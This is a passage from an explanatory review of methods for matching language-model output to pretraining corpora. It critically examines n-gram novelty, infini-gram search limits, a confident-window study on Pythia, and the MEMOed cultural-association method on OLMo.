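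These lengths are enough to calculate the novelty for every *n*. An n-gram is novel exactly when the longest non-novel suffix at its last token is shorter than *n*. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the length at token *i* and the text has |*Q*| tokens, then

$$n\text{-novelty} = \frac{\#\{i : L_i < n\} - (n-1)}{|Q| - (n-1)}$$

The formula subtracts *n* − 1 from both the numerator and the denominator because the first *n* − 1 tokens cannot end an n-gram. For *n* = 3, four of the five lengths are below 3, so the fraction is (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 2/3, as in the table.

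### How model text compares with human text

Merrill and colleagues had Pythia-12B write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, without a prompt, and compared them with its training text, the Pile. For human writing, they first tried documents held out from the Pile, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. They instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers from Dolma that were written after the Pile was complete.

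| Length of run | Novel in Pythia-12B's text | Novel in human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model's text was slightly more novel than human text for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. The caption to the paper's main chart reverses this. Of the model's ten-token runs, 7% occurred in the Pile, compared with 2% of those in human text that could not have been copied into it.

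Part of this gap may arise because many of the model's long matches were software licences and standard pieces of code, which Reddit posts and scientific papers rarely contain. The mean longest match was 6.2 tokens for Pythia-12B and 4.7 for the human text. But in a similar test by Liu and colleagues on human documents from all of the Pile's sources, including code, the longest match before each token averaged about eight tokens, even after they removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. They used a different tokeniser, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

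The results are more mixed when models and people do the same tasks. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both on three kinds of writing in *Beyond Memorization*, an alternative title of the novelty paper discussed earlier. In story endings, 53% of Pythia-12B's five-token runs were novel, compared with 52% of people's. The figures were 57% and 51% for lines of poetry, and 67% and 75% for solutions to practical problems, the only task in which the model matched the Pile clearly more often than people did.

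The match rate also depends heavily on generation settings. Merrill and colleagues found that, with the same model and corpus, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of ten-token runs that appear in the corpus from 7% to 29%. Larger models also had longer matches on average, from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest.

High novelty doesn't imply good writing, since nonsense is often novel. Merrill and colleagues point out, for example, that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" does not occur in Dolma. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) collected 8,618 judgements from expert writers on passages by people and models. About 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter did not strike the writers as creative.

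### Spelling, inflections and acronyms

An exact search treats "haemoglobin" and "hemoglobin" as unrelated. If a model uses the British spelling of a rare term and the corpus contains only the American spelling, the search counts the term as unmatched, although the model may well have learned the word from documents that use the American spelling. Differences in capitalization and hyphenation cause the same problem.

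Researchers can search for several variants of a term at once by joining them with OR, as in "haemoglobin OR hemoglobin", according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation. This finds only the variants they list. The search engine by Yoneda and colleagues can find some others automatically because it compares word embeddings and so accepts "medals" for "medal", but this matches by meaning rather than exact text.

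Whether a search for "plasmid" also finds "plasmids" depends on how the engine divides the text. Infini-gram only finds matches that begin and end at token boundaries, so it finds the plural if its tokeniser splits "plasmids" into "plasmid" and "s", but not if "plasmids" is a single token. A search by character would always find the plural, but a search for "salt" would also find "basalt". Adding a space on each side of "salt" would prevent this but miss "salt" before a comma.

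Acronyms can produce false matches as well as missed ones. In cryptography, "ECC" means elliptic-curve cryptography, but in computer memory it means error-correcting code. If a model writes "ECC", an exact search will match documents about either and miss those that only spell out the full name.

One way to separate the meanings is to search for "ECC AND elliptic curve". Infini-gram counts the places where the two strings appear within 100 tokens of each other, a limit the user can raise to 1,000. When either string has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random sample and estimates the total. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero even for a simple pair such as "birds" and "oil", and a researcher who accepted that count would wrongly record a common association as missing.

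### When two tokenisers split a term differently

Infini-gram searches for a sequence of tokens rather than letters, so it can miss text that is in the corpus when the model and the index use different tokenisers. Suppose the model's tokeniser splits "tokamak" into "tok" and "amak", while the index stores it as "to", "kam" and "ak". A researcher cuts the model's output into six-token windows, and one of them begins with "amak", which the index's tokeniser might split into "am" and "ak". The search then finds nothing, even if the corpus contains the exact sentence.

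The tokeniser also affects how much text a window covers. The Pile has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokeniser and 383 billion with Llama 2's, which infini-gram's public index of the Pile uses. Six Pythia tokens therefore cover about as much text as seven Llama 2 tokens. Since longer runs of text match less often, two studies that both report a rate for six-token windows may not be comparable if they use different tokenisers.

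Building an index with the model's own tokeniser helps, so Liu and colleagues made three versions of their indexes of the Pile and RedPajama. OLMoTrace instead converts each response to Llama 2 tokens and accepts only spans of whole words, so it never searches for a fragment like "amak".

Another solution is to index the bytes of the original text instead of tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a compressed form of the suffix array. Its index is 44% as large as the text, whereas infini-gram's is several times larger than the text. But its searches are slower. Short strings took up to 0.4 seconds to count, and strings of 1,000 characters took 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* documentation, a search can begin or end at any character but is still case-sensitive. The public version includes the Pile but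 not Dolma.

### Renamed identifiers in code

Programmers often copy code and change its identifiers, the names of variables and functions. Models can do the same, and each new name breaks a long exact match into shorter pieces. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well OLMoTrace works on code with renamed identifiers.

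The test fragments were 7 to 480 tokens long and came from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, so the correct source of each was known. Each word that had more than three characters and appeared more than twice in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout that fragment by a random string. The search tool then ranked possible sources for each fragment. A fragment scored 100 if its correct source came first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

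Gurioli and colleagues compared OLMoTrace with their own hybrid method, which uses embeddings to pick 100 candidates and then compares fingerprints (sets of short character sequences converted to numbers). A new name changes only some of the fingerprints.

| Fragment length (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 | +15.6 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 | −3.6 |
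| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 | −29.7 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 | −45.3 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 | −42.0 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 98.2 | −39.1 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 | −32.0 |

OLMoTrace scored higher than the other method on the shortest fragments, which seldom contain a renamed identifier, but 29.7 to 45.3 points lower on fragments of 30 tokens or more. Longer fragments gave both methods more text to use, so OLMoTrace's score still rose with length. It rose less than the other method's because the new names left OLMoTrace with short spans that many other documents also contained.

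The comparison may slightly favour the hybrid method. Its scores come from tests that applied the renaming procedure only half the time, whereas the paper describes OLMoTrace's fragments as renamed. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the hybrid method's average score fell by only four points when the team raised the chance of replacing a word from 10% to 60%.

The fragments came from existing code, not from a model, and a model would choose more natural names than random strings. The test also measured whether a tool could find one particular source, which is harder than finding any match. A study that counts six-token windows could still record many matches in renamed code, because the code between the new names would be unchanged, while a study that requires a 50-token match might find none.

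## Match rates in four scientific vocabularies

Wuhrmann and colleagues chose six-token windows to test the common assumption that when a language model writes a long stretch with great confidence, it is either copying its training text or repeating itself. They had a model write about four scientific subjects, then searched its pretraining corpus for the windows it was most confident about. Most of these windows did not appear in the corpus.

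### Selecting the confident windows

The team tested Pythia-6.9B on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. These subjects have distinctive vocabularies, and the team knew them well enough to check the output. For each subject, they took 40 Wikipedia articles from the Pile and a random passage of 20 to 40 tokens from each. The model continued every passage five times. The paper counts this as 800 prompts, but only 160 are different.

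At each step, the program kept the 20 most probable tokens (top-k), narrowed them to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 80% (top-p), and drew one at a temperature of 0.7.

A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability. Wuhrmann and colleagues kept tokens whose perplexity had a base-2 logarithm of at most 0.152. This is the same as requiring a probability of at least 0.9, because

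$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}=\frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{\ln 2}=\frac{0.1054}{0.6931}=0.152$$

Surprisal is measured in bits and rises as a token's probability falls. A token with a probability of 0.8 has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and fails the test.

The team split each run of six or more qualifying tokens, such as "string of characters that is used to decrypt", into overlapping windows. The runs averaged 12 to 14 tokens, depending on the subject.

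Within these runs, the model would always write the same window given the same preceding text. A token with a probability of 0.9 meets the 80% threshold by itself, so the top-p rule discards every other token (assuming the software applies the temperature first, as is usual).

### Results by subject

The team counted how often each window occurs in the Pile, using infini-gram.

| Subject | Windows | Matched | Share matched | Share repeating the prompt |
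| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 988 | 659 | 67% | 7.9% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 505 | 38% | 32% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 481 | 36% | 29% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 264 | 25% | 15% |
| Total | 4,701 | 1,909 | 41% | 21% |

The paper's introduction gives the unmatched share as 30% to 60%, but three of the four subjects were above that range. The share was 33% for drugs, 62% for cryptography, 64% for genetics and 75% for nuclear physics. The total for repeats is also slightly off because it is an unweighted average of the four subjects' shares. The pooled share is about 22%.

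Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest that drugs had the highest match rate because drug names are long and repetitive, and because the Pile contains a lot of biomedical literature and probably less on nuclear physics. They didn't measure how much text the Pile has on each subject. Genetics is a problem for this explanation because biomedical papers discuss it often, but its match rate was about the same as cryptography's.

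### Four bands by number of matches

The team also sorted the windows into four bands.

| Band | Matches | Cryptography | Drugs | Genetics | Nuclear physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic coherence | 0 | 62% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Memorisation | 1 to 4 | 11% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Segmental replication | 5 to 49 | 13% | 9.3% | 11% | 9.3% |
| Frequently encountered text | More than 50 | 14% | 50% | 17% | 8% |

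Wuhrmann and colleagues interpret the first band as coherent text that the model composed itself. They think the second contains highly specific knowledge that researchers can trace to its origin, which could help detect leaks of private data. They see the third as niche information and standard phrases that several sources share, such as "used for PET and SPECT imaging". The last covers common expressions and, at the highest counts, boilerplate such as licence terms. About 20% of all windows fall into the two middle bands, where a person could read every match.

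The paper acknowledges that the cut-offs of 5 and 50 are arbitrary and that the counts show no clear clusters. A window with exactly 50 matches belongs to no band. The label "memorisation" is the hardest to defend. One of the paper's examples, "of information that is used to encrypt", is an ordinary phrase that is rare in that exact form, and is hardly specific knowledge.

A low count isn't good evidence of memorisation. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia-12B predicts a string's last token more confidently the more often the string occurs in the Pile, and concluded that models are more likely to memorise and copy frequent strings. If so, the band with more than 50 matches should contain more memorised text than the band with one to four.

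Most of the drug vocabulary's lead in match rate comes from phrases that are common in the Pile. Three quarters of the matched drug windows are in the top frequency band, compared with a third to a half for the other subjects. If a frequency ceiling removed that band, the match rates would be about 34% for drugs, 28% for cryptography, 23% for genetics and 19% for nuclear physics, and the gap between the highest and lowest would shrink from 42 points to 15.

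### Windows that repeat the prompt

The prompts came from the Pile, so any window the model copied exactly from its prompt should have at least one match. In one case, the model repeatedly copied two sentences about cryptography standards from its prompt, and each copy added more windows to the count.

Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the repeats to the specialised keywords in the prompts. They list the use of prompts from the Pile as a limitation that inflates some counts, but don't estimate by how much. The published figures allow a rough calculation. If every repeat had a match, leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 41% to about 24%. The rate would fall to 9% for cryptography, 10% for genetics and 12% for nuclear physics, but only to 64% for drugs. If none did, leaving them out would raise the overall rate to 52%.

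The lower figures are probably more accurate. The paper's text reports the repeats as a fraction of the matched windows, although a table caption describes them as a share of all windows. Some repeats may copy the prompt only in part, and others may not have been matched because Pythia and the index use different tokenisers. Even so, most of the matches in cryptography and genetics may be text the model copied from its prompt.

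Many of these copies could also have ended up in the "memorisation" band. The Pile includes Wikipedia three times, and the size of infini-gram's index suggests that it contains all three. A phrase that occurs in only one Wikipedia article would then have three matches. If the model repeated that phrase from the prompt, the study would classify it as memorised.

### How many independent observations?

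Neighbouring windows share five of their six tokens, so they often match or fail together. Judging by the average lengths, the 4,701 windows come from only about 580 separate runs, which the model wrote in response to 160 passages.

The paper gives no margins of error. If all 1,337 genetics windows were independent, the 95% margin for the genetics rate would be about 2.6 percentage points either way. If each of the 40 passages counted as one observation instead, the margin would be about 15 points. On the second, more cautious assumption, the differences between cryptography, genetics and nuclear physics could easily be due to chance, but the higher rate for drugs probably isn't. The margins could be even wider if most of a subject's windows came from a few looping outputs.

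### Model size and temperature

Wuhrmann and colleagues repeated the genetics test with other Pythia models. The last column below gives the match rate recalculated without prompt repeats, assuming that every repeat had a match.

| Parameters | Windows | Share matched | Prompt repeats | Share matched without repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 8,528 | 34% | 118 | 33% |
| 160 million | 3,676 | 36% | 428 | 27% |
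| 410 million | 2,274 | 31% | 470 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 2,766 | 32% | 752 | 6% |
| 1.4 billion | 2,123 | 32% | 334 | 19% |
| 2.8 billion | 1,714 | 28% | 402 | 7% |
| 6.9 billion | 1,337 | 36% | 386 | 10% |

The number of confident windows fell sharply as the models grew, but the share with a match stayed between 28% and 36%, with no steady trend. The match rate excluding repeats may still have fallen considerably, because repeats made up 1% of the smallest model's windows and 29% of the largest model's.

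That would be the opposite of Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models matched the Pile more. But they gave the models no prompt and searched everything the models wrote, not just the confident parts. Many of the smallest model's 8,528 windows may also come from loops.

Temperature also made little difference to the published rate. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the share of windows that matched stayed between 31% and 36%, while the number of windows fell from 8,787 to 1,337. Without the repeats, and on the same assumption, the rate would be about 27% at a temperature of 0.2 and 10% at 0.7. This drop agrees with Merrill and colleagues' finding that text matches the corpus more often at lower temperatures.

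Changing the temperature also changes which tokens count as confident, because the study calculates probabilities after applying it. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the more likely token reaches 0.9 if its probability is 0.82 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it needs only 0.61. Some of the extra windows at low temperatures are therefore passages where the model would not be especially confident at a temperature of 1.

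### What an unmatched window shows

An unmatched window shows that a model can be very confident about a string that the search can't find in its training text. If the search is right, the model didn't copy the whole string from the corpus. Some of these strings are sensible, such as "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", which is evidence against the assumption that confident text must be either copied or degenerate.

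The evidence is weaker than the 59% unmatched share suggests, because the totals appear to include some looping text. Wuhrmann and colleagues left loops out of their chart of the bands but encountered them in the experiments. Once a model is in a loop, its predictions reach very high probability, even where one repetition ends and another begins, and a window that spans this boundary may well occur nowhere else. Models of DNA have a similar problem. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), the most predictable continuations were mostly repetitive sequences, and continuations that matched the training data tended to be less predictable.

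Ordinary text also often contains short strings that are absent from a large corpus. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 21% of the four-word strings and 44% of the five-word strings in a set of everyday questions don't occur in RedPajama, a corpus more than three times the size of the Pile.

A model's confidence can come from the preceding text instead of a stored phrase. Wuhrmann and colleagues calculated each window's standalone perplexity, its average perplexity when the model sees the window without the preceding text. For "a sudden influx of fast neutrons", this perplexity was above 2<sup>12</sup>, which corresponds to an average probability of less than 1 in 4,000 per token. With the preceding text included, the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9.

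The 41% is an attribution rate for short phrases in scientific writing, and the rate for the specialist terms themselves could be much higher. An unmatched window doesn't show that the model used an unfamiliar term, because every word in it may occur thousands of times in the corpus. "Computationally indistinguishable", for example, is standard in cryptography. A matched window can also contain no specialist term at all, such as "alcohol, sugar, water, and".

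A matched window doesn't identify the model's source. In one output, the model described a key as a secret "known only to the sender and" receiver, and the only match in the Pile was in software documentation. The window didn't mention message authentication codes, but both the prompt and the document were about them. Wuhrmann and colleagues cautiously suggest that matching documents may tend to share the output's context. But a phrase about a secret shared by a sender and a receiver is likely to come from a text on cryptography anyway, so this one case is weak evidence.

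The study also lacks a comparison group. The team searched only for confident windows, so it is unclear whether 41% is high or low. Searching for less confident windows from the same outputs would show whether confidence makes a match more likely, and text from new Wikipedia articles on the same subjects would show how often human writing matches.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this test on a newer open model such as Olmo 3. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) came closest in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They searched the training corpora of three open models for the models' output, including that of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before any fine-tuning. They used the same temperature as Wuhrmann and colleagues but didn't select confident passages or separate the results by subject. For each output of up to 256 tokens, they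 recorded the longest span that occurred in the corpus.

Their results suggest that prompts taken from the training text can raise the match rate considerably. When Olmo 3 continued the first 50 tokens of a training document, 9.0% of its outputs contained a matching span of at least 50 tokens. The figure was 0.8% after everyday sentences and 1.7% after sentences chosen to resemble the training data. The team had removed any sentence that occurred whole in the corpus, Dolma 3, including 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences.

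The effect on six-token windows may be smaller. Merrill and colleagues prompted Pythia-12B with the first 100 tokens of training documents and found that the novelty of its output at each length barely changed, although the mean longest match rose from 6.2 to 7.6 tokens. Wuhrmann and colleagues' prompts therefore probably raised the match rate mainly because the model repeated them.

Barmina and colleagues also give a reason to doubt Wuhrmann and colleagues' assumption that six tokens are long enough to avoid random matches. Barmina's prompts were sentences that did not occur whole in the training data, yet the longest span each one shared with it averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens. The models' outputs after these prompts had longest spans of 13 to 18 tokens, but the comparison isn't fair because the outputs could be up to 256 tokens long, while the prompts averaged 11 to 15, and a longer text has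 more chances to contain a long match.

Repeating the four-subject test on Olmo 3 would take a lot of processor time and storage, but it would be feasible. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index Dolma 3, and the index takes up 52 terabytes. Their open-source search tool traced 64 passages in about seven seconds.

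## Association: whether documents tie the term to the subject

Li and colleagues went beyond exact matching in their study of food and clothing. Their method, MEMOed (short for "memorisation from pretraining document"), ignores any document that doesn't link the food or garment to a particular culture. It then compares how often such links occur for different cultures.

### Foods and clothes for 110 cultures

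The team used OLMo-7B and searched Dolma, its pretraining corpus. They gave the model the start of a sentence about a neighbour of some nationality, and the model had to say what this neighbour "probably likes to eat" at dinner or "is probably wearing". It completed each sentence 100 times with "he", 100 times with "she" and 100 times with "my neighbor". That makes 300 responses per culture and topic, or 33,000 per topic. (The list of 110 cultures includes Finland twice.)

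A second language model, Llama 3 70B, picked out the items in each response. It found 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 distinct items of clothing. The sampling settings had little effect, as results from higher and lower temperatures and different top-k limits overlapped with the originals by more than 90%.

### Which documents count

For each item, the team retrieved the documents in Dolma that contain it and counted how often each one mentions each culture, by country name or nationality. They then calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for the culture in question:

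$$d_{SNR}=\log_2\frac{\text{mentions of this culture}}{\text{mentions of all other cultures}+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0 means the document mentions this culture as often as all other cultures combined, and −1 means half as often.

A document is contributory, meaning that it links the item to the culture, if the ratio is 0 or higher and the item and the culture's name occur within 2,048 tokens of each other (the longest text OLMo-7B can process at once). It is also contributory if the ratio is between −1 and 0 and the two are no more than two sentences apart.

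An imaginary article on noodle soups mentions Vietnam six times, Thailand three times and China once. "Pho" appears 40 tokens from the nearest "Vietnamese". For Vietnam, the ratio is log<sub>2</sub>(6/4), or 0.58, so the article links pho to Vietnam. For Thailand, it is log<sub>2</sub>(3/7), or −1.22, so the article doesn't count as linking pho to Thailand, even if "Thai" is right next to "pho".

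If the writer adds a paragraph on colonial history that mentions France four times, Vietnam's ratio falls to log<sub>2</sub>(6/8), or −0.42. The article then counts only if "pho" is within two sentences of a mention of Vietnam. With five more mentions of France, the ratio would be −1.12 and the article would not count at all.

These rules exclude some documents that state the link clearly. A table of national dishes that names 20 countries once each has a ratio of log<sub>2</sub>(1/19), or −4.2, for every country, so it counts for none of them. However, a document that mentions only one culture qualifies even if the food comes up a thousand tokens later. One document that linked wonton noodle soup to China was mainly about Chinese New Year, although it described the food people prepare for it.

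The counts also depend on names that have more than one meaning. Georgia is a US state as well as a country, and Jordan is also a brand of sports shoe, which could affect the counts for clothing. The paper does not describe any step for separating these meanings.

### From documents to a label

The contribution score is the share of an item's documents that are contributory for a given culture:

$$CS=\frac{\text{contributory documents for the item and culture}}{\text{all documents containing the item}}$$

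The team calculated this score for every culture for which the model had named the item. To find cultures that stood out, they used the z-score, the number of standard deviations a value lies above the average. They counted an item as memorised for a culture if its z-score was at least 2.6. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 200 is that high.

Suppose the model generates "pho" for ten cultures. Of the documents that contain "pho", 40% are contributory for Vietnam, 5% for the United States and 1% for each of the other eight. The average is 5.3% and the standard deviation is 11.6 percentage points. Vietnam's z-score is (40 − 5.3)/11.6, or 3.0, so pho counts as memorised for Vietnam. The z-score for the United States is about zero.

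In Li and colleagues' examples, biryani has a z-score of 3.86 and counts as memorised for India, while roast turkey scores no higher than 1.47. Of five foods the model named for Malaysia, nasi lemak (rice cooked in coconut milk) counted as memorised, but anchovies, cucumber, vegetable salad and sushi did not.

Z-scores are unreliable for small groups, so when the model named an item for five or fewer cultures, the culture with the highest contribution score gets the label, provided that score is above 1/110 (about 0.9%).

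### Results by item and by response

An item that isn't memorised may have a diffuse association, meaning that the model named it for at least 55 of the 110 cultures, as it did with rice, chicken and jeans. It may instead be a weak-association generalisation, which looks like a broader description of a memorised item, such as "gown" for the Vietnamese *ao dai*, or a variation on a diffuse one, such as "black t-shirt".

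| Distinct items | Food | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised | 1,098 (46%) | 258 (26%) |
| Diffuse | 98 (4%) | 110 (11%) |
| Weak, from a memorised item | 713 (30%) | 317 (32%) |
| Weak, from a diffuse item | 180 (8%) | 332 (33%) |
| All items | 2,370 | 1,002 |

The remaining foods include typing errors, brand names and invented items. The clothing categories add up to 1,017, which is more than the total, so either some items are in two categories or the counts are slightly wrong.

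A response is a cross-culture generalisation when the model names an item for one culture that counts as memorised only for another, such as a kimono for a South Korean neighbour.

| Share of responses | Food | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | 79% | 91% |
| Cross-culture | 11% | 4% |
| Weak, from a memorised item | 5% | 3% |

For food, the memorised share is far lower among responses than among distinct items because the model repeatedly named the same 98 diffuse foods. The shares add up to about 99%, so each response apparently counts once, even though it can name several items. It isn't clear how the team classified a response such as "rice and biryani", which contains a diffuse item and a memorised one.

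The rates behind the averages also differ widely between cultures. Memorised foods made up 42% of the responses for Mexico, almost 30% for India, 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago. Mexico and India account for about a sixth of the 4.1% average.

*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) also reports that recipes written by language models converge on common ingredients (onion, garlic, salt, pepper, oil, sugar and flour), largely regardless of the culture. People who adapted the same kinds of recipes kept almost all of the original ingredients.

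### Frequency in the corpus

Li and colleagues tested whether these patterns follow from how often cultures and items occur in Dolma. They used rank correlations, where 1 means two measures give the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Food | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A culture's documents and its number of memorised items | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| A diffuse item's relative frequency and the number of cultures it was named for | 0.52 | 0.55 |
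| A culture's documents on the topic and how often its memorised items appear for other cultures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| A culture's documents on the topic and the share of its responses with other cultures' items | −0.52 | −0.10 |
| A culture's number of memorised items and of generalisations from them | −0.03 | 0.17 |

The first correlation leaves a lot unexplained. Li and colleagues' conference slides give figures for four countries:

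| Country | Documents in Dolma | Memorised foods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 173.2 million | 58 |
| Mexico | 60.3 million | 57 |
| New Zealand | 31.4 million | 0 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2.6 million | 0 |

Mexico has almost as many memorised foods as China but about a third as many documents. This may be because many documents about a country have nothing to do with food. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that a language model's distinctive internal features for Russia mostly concern sanctions and international relations, while those for other European countries concern culture, cuisine and national identity.

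Part of the correlation may also come from the method. The contribution score does not adjust for how common a culture is in the corpus. China appears in about 67 times as many documents as Trinidad, so if documents about a food mentioned countries at random, China would appear in about 67 times as many of them. A food has to be very closely tied to Trinidad to overcome this difference. Frequent cultures could therefore have more memorised foods even if the model had learned about all cultures equally well. Dividing each contribution score by the culture's share of all documents would reduce this bias.

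New Zealand's zero may have a similar explanation. Both New Zealand and Australia claim the dessert pavlova, for example. If the model named it for only those two countries, the rule for small groups would give the label only to the country with more contributory documents.

A lack of text is still a plausible reason why the model knows less about some cultures. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) finds that a few places dominate the cultural content of both pretraining and fine-tuning data, while many others rarely appear. It also points out that text about the rarely mentioned places is often in languages that are also rare in the data. Dolma's English-only filter makes this shortage worse for OLMo.

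### Why the same foods keep appearing

Li and colleagues attribute diffuse associations to very frequent items crowding out rarer ones. They measured this with an overshadowing ratio. For each diffuse item, they divided its count in the corpus by the count of each memorised item and averaged the results. Almost all the diffuse clothing items had a ratio above 1,000.

The team takes this to mean that diffuse items are at least 1,000 times as frequent as memorised ones, but a single rare memorised item can inflate an average of ratios. Suppose 99 memorised items occur 100,000 times each and one occurs ten times. A diffuse item that occurs 100,000 times has a ratio of 1 with each of the first 99 and 10,000 with the last. Its average ratio is about 101, although it is only as frequent as 99 of the 100 memorised items. This doesn't affect the rank correlations, because every diffuse item's count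 is compared with the same memorised items, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by the count.

Diffuse items are not always neutral between cultures. For the United States, 96% of clothing responses consisted of diffuse items and only 3% were memorised, although the country is one of the most frequent in Dolma and has many distinct memorised items. The model may associate jeans and shirts with Americans and also use them as its default for everyone else. Similarly, *The Culture Within* (2026) found that naming the United States in a prompt changed the internal state of three other models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, less than naming any other country, as if the United States were already the default.

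### Borrowed and broader items

The model more often assigned items from frequently mentioned cultures to rarely mentioned ones than the reverse. About 19% of its food responses for Trinidad were items memorised for other cultures, including chow mein (China), boiled yam (Nigeria) and channa, or chickpeas (Pakistan).

The cross-culture label doesn't mean that the model made a mistake. Curried channa gets the label for Trinidad, where it is the filling of doubles, one of the best-known street foods. Hijab gets it for Saudi Arabia, where many women wear one, because the term counts as memorised for Iran. Biryani gets it for Pakistan. A kimono for a South Korean neighbour also gets the label, though it is more clearly wrong.

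Li and colleagues suggest that items spread this way when two cultures often appear together in documents on the same topic. To test this, they chose four items and extracted keywords from documents that mention the item and both cultures. The keywords for biryani in India and Pakistan were about recipes and restaurants, and those for hijab in Iran and Saudi Arabia were about women, religion and politics. The keywords for kimono in Japan and El Salvador included "martial", "dell" and "laptop", which look accidental. They didn't examine pairs of cultures where the item failed to spread, so it is unclear whether shared documents make spreading more likely.

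The evidence for weak-association generalisation is weaker. The team asked a fine-tuned version of OLMo to define each memorised item, then looked for other items whose words overlapped with the definition. If the model defines a kimono as a kind of robe, "robe" counts as a generalisation from "kimono". But "robe" is an ordinary English word that the model could have learned from many other documents, so the overlap shows that the two words are related in meaning, not that the model derived one from the other. The lack of a clear correlation between a culture's memorised items and its generalisations also gives the idea little support.

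### Agreement with people

The team recruited 257 people born in eight countries, all living in the United States, and asked whether items were emblematic of their own culture or originated there. Three people judged each item. The method's labels had a weighted F1 score of 0.67 for food and 0.845 for clothing when compared with these answers.

An F1 score for emblematic items combines the share of memorised items that people called emblematic with the share of emblematic items that the method labelled memorised. The weighted F1 score is the average of this score and the one for non-emblematic items, each weighted by the number of items in its group.

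This makes a high score easy to reach when emblematic items are rare. If only ten of 100 garments were emblematic, a method that labelled none of the 100 as memorised would have a weighted F1 score of 0.85, slightly above the 0.845 that the paper's method scored for clothing. The paper doesn't give the share of emblematic items, so its score could indicate good agreement or very little.

Some disagreement is reasonable because the two questions differ. The method labelled "business suit" as memorised for Japan and "western style bridal gown" for India. As Li and colleagues point out, people wear both in those countries, even if neither is emblematic. Annotators could also accept a dish for more than one culture. Their instructions gave *ayam goreng*, a fried chicken dish, as an example emblematic of both Malaysia and Indonesia. The method seldom labels a food as memorised for more than one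 culture. It averages about 11 memorised foods per culture, which makes about 1,200 food-culture pairs for 1,098 distinct foods.

### The largest possible z-score

The highest possible z-score depends on the number of values in the group. In small groups it is below 2.6, so no value can reach the cut-off, a flaw that Li and colleagues don't mention.

The highest z-score occurs when one value stands out and all the others are equal. Let one culture have a contribution score of *a* and the other *n* − 1 cultures have zero. The average is *a*/*n*, so the first culture is *a*(*n* − 1)/*n* above it. The standard deviation is

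$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\frac{a(n-1)}{n}\right)^2+(n-1)\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\frac{a\sqrt{n-1}}{n}$$

Dividing the deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives a z-score of √(*n* − 1), however large *a* is. This uses the population formula for the standard deviation, which divides by *n*. The sample formula divides by *n* − 1 instead, and Shiffler proved in 1988 that it gives a smaller maximum z-score of (*n* − 1)/√*n*.

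| Cultures the model named the item for | Limit, population formula | Limit, sample formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.24 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.85 |

An item that the model named for six or seven cultures can therefore never count as memorised, and with the sample formula the same is true for eight. Neither the paper nor the documentation of Li and colleagues' code specifies which formula the team used. The rule for small groups only covers items with up to five cultures. (The paper's wording is "less than five", but its formula includes five.)

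In the earlier example, pho counted as memorised for Vietnam because the model named it for ten cultures. If the model had named it for only seven, leaving out three of the cultures with a contribution score of 1%, Vietnam's z-score would be at most 2.4 and pho would not count, even though the documents were the same. If the model had named it for only five, the other rule would apply and pho would count again.

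Items that several cultures share face a stricter limit. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, prove that when *k* values out of *n* stand out, the highest possible z-score under the sample formula is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}$$

Two cultures with equal scores can reach 2.6 only if the model names the item for at least 17 cultures in total (16 with the population formula). Four cultures with equal scores would need a total of at least 32.

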